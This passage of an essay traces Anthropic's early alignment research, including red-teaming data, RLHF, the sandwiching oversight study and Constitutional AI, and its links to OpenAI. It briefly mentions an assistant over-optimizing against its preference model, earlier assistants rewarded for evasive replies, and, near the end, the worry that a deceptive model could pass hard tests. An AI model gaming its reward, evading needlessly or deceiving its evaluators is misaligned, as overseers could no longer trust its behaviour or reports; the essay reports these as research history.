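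The two goals conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other, though a model trained on both learned to predict both. Part of the conflict arose because red-teamers always chose the worse reply, so the assistant learned from their data what to avoid but rarely how to respond well to a harmful request.

The researchers retrained the preference models and the assistant about once a week on fresh feedback, which improved the assistant. This addressed, on a large scale, a problem Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017, when agents trained only on early feedback learned odd strategies. The Anthropic researchers also found a way to detect over-optimization without collecting new human judgements. They trained one preference model on each half of their data, trained the assistant against the first, and scored its answers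 with the second. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the answers too highly. For much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the assistant's KL divergence from its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward required four times the divergence.

Training on human feedback had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests. At Anthropic it lowered the scores of small models, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on all but one of the tests given without worked examples. Researchers with only small models would have concluded that this kind of training makes models less capable. This supports the argument that safety researchers need large models, though it doesn't show that they need the largest ones.

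Deep Ganguli, who led the work of collecting the red-team data, was also the lead author of a separate red-teaming study in 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the study tested models of different sizes for offensive output to find and reduce harms. Anthropic then reused the prompts to train its next assistant.

### Oversight with AI help

Anthropic published its first paper mainly about scalable oversight, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues), in November 2022. Like OpenAI's digit game and physics debates, it addressed how to test supervision by people who don't know the right answer. The paper adopted sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary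 people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result.

For a first trial, the team replaced the experts with an answer key and limited participants to chatting with the model. One group answered difficult exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

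Each group had only five members, and the researchers excluded the best one in each because that person, working alone, had beaten the model. On the exam questions, this participant scored 84 percent unaided, compared with 57 percent for the other four. The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it leaves four people per task. Bowman and colleagues described the experiment as a proof of concept. They listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as methods researchers could test the same way, but did not test them.

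The following month, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced Anthropic's most original early method. People still judged which answers were helpful, but a model took over judging which were harmful, using about ten written principles that the researchers called a constitution. Training had four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
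2. The model criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, often several times with different principles. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the final versions.
3. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to further prompts, and a model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle.
4. A preference model learns from these choices and from people's choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score highly on it.

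Contractors judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because the contractors who trained the earlier assistant had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, while those who compared the models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer idea of what the team wanted, which human labellers could also have followed.

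Constitutional AI resembles recursive reward modeling in using AI systems to evaluate AI systems. But in DeepMind's proposal the AI systems help a person make the final judgement, while in Constitutional AI a model judges harm alone. The task was also easier than the ones that had motivated the older proposals, because people can easily tell that advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, is harmful. The method saved labour and made the rules explicit, but it didn't test whether AI feedback can be trusted where people can't check it. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of supervision can keep working only if the supervising model becomes more capable along with the system it supervises and remains aligned.

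### The papers beside OpenAI's earlier work

In the table, "people" means someone who had done that kind of research at OpenAI led the project or built a main part of it. "Method" means the project used a technique OpenAI had developed, alone or with DeepMind. "Question" means only the problem came from OpenAI.

| Publication | Interpretability | Scaling research | Human feedback | Scalable oversight |
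|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, Askell and colleagues, Dec 2021 | – | People, method | Method | – |
| Transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues, Dec 2021 | People, part of the method | – | – | – |
| Assistant trained with RLHF, Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | – | People, method | People, method | – |
| Red-teaming study, 2022 | – | Question | Method | – |
| Sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues, Nov 2022 | – | – | – | Question |
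| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues, Dec 2022 | – | Method | Method, with AI feedback added | Question |

The "people" entry under human feedback refers to Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. At Anthropic, Amodei led the building and testing of the reinforcement learning system, and Brown led the engineering. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling laws paper, conceived and led both the general assistant project and the RLHF project that followed it. This may be why both papers measured almost everything against model size.

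The table probably understates Anthropic's scaling research, because the company wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. The same people had published the scaling laws while at OpenAI, so their move changed what they disclosed to competitors. Publications can't show how much of this research they continued in private.

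During the same two years, OpenAI published its work on book summaries, WebGPT, InstructGPT and model-written critiques, as well as the 2022 statement of its approach. DeepMind published "Alignment of Language Agents" and its work on the chatbot Sparrow and GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. OpenAI continued to work on scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues wrote that there had been few experiments on the subject and named two exceptions, OpenAI's book summaries and its critiques.

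### Other explanations for the overlap

Researchers at all three laboratories had read "Concrete Problems", and Anthropic cited it for the idea of scalable oversight. The paper could explain why the laboratories worked on some of the same questions, but not why Anthropic worked on interpretability, which it mentioned in one line, or on scaling laws, which came later. Its influence is also hard to separate from inheritance, since its two lead authors, Amodei and Olah, helped found Anthropic.

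A stronger rival explanation is that everyone moved towards the same work because language models had become capable. This fits the use of human feedback fairly well, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all training assistants with it by 2022. Google's chatbot LaMDA is a partial test. Google also trained it to be useful and safe, but according to Bai and colleagues it used supervised learning and had people rate single answers instead of comparing two. The three laboratories that used comparisons and reinforcement learning all employed people who had helped write OpenAI's earlier papers, including Irving at DeepMind. One exception is weak evidence, but it suggests that the method spread partly because researchers moved between laboratories.

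Language models do little to explain why interpretability research moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI had GPT-3 and kept several of the Clarity team's members, yet most of its interpretability research stopped when Olah left. DeepMind's Alignment team was building similar tools by spring 2022, after Anthropic had published its first results.

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic's later recruits determined its research. Authorship partly supports this. Reports varied on how many people had followed the founders. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine besides the Amodeis, and Tech Brew counted about twelve. The staffing records identify 13 people, and the first assistant paper lists 12 of them among its 22 authors. A year later, "Constitutional AI" listed 11 of them among its 51 authors, so their share had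 fallen from 55 to 22 percent. Newcomers also did much of the work. For example, Yuntao Bai ran most of the experiments for the RLHF assistant.

The argument that recruits, rather than founders, shaped Anthropic's early research is strongest for scalable oversight. Sam Bowman was in the acknowledgements of the first assistant paper in 2021 but was not an author. By late 2022 he was the first author of the sandwiching study, whose design came from neither OpenAI nor the founders. The argument is weak for the work on assistants and transformer circuits, because the founders Kaplan and Olah led those projects from the beginning.

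Ideas could also reach Anthropic without anyone changing jobs. Christiano, Leike, Hilton and Wu commented on the draft of its RLHF paper, though none of them worked there. Some of the methods that look inherited may have come through published papers and conversations.

### A portfolio for easy and hard cases

In March 2023 Anthropic explained how its projects fitted together. The earlier agendas had sorted problems by the kind of failure. Anthropic instead started from uncertainty about how hard the problem would turn out to be, and described three scenarios:

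- In **optimistic scenarios**, methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In **intermediate scenarios**, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to matter most here.
- In **pessimistic scenarios**, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world not to build one.

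Anthropic separated work on training safer systems, which it called alignment capabilities, from alignment science, which checks whether the training has worked. RLHF and debate belong to the first, and interpretability and red teaming to the second, which is close to DeepMind's idea of assurance. On the disputed question of whether RLHF was safety research, Anthropic wrote that it was, because later methods such as Constitutional AI depended on it.

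Two of its six research areas went well beyond what OpenAI's group had published. One was to train small models to have dangerous traits such as deception, in order to study how these traits arise. The other was to trace a model's outputs back to the training data that influenced them. A third area, rewarding a model for following steps that people understand and not just for good results, was closer to amplification.

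Spreading research across scenarios is sensible when nobody knows which one is real, but it can also justify almost any project. The plan is useful only if Anthropic can recognise a pessimistic scenario in time to act on it. The company admitted that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, since a deceptive model could pass even very hard tests. It thought telling the two apart was nearly impossible by other methods but "merely very difficult with interpretability".
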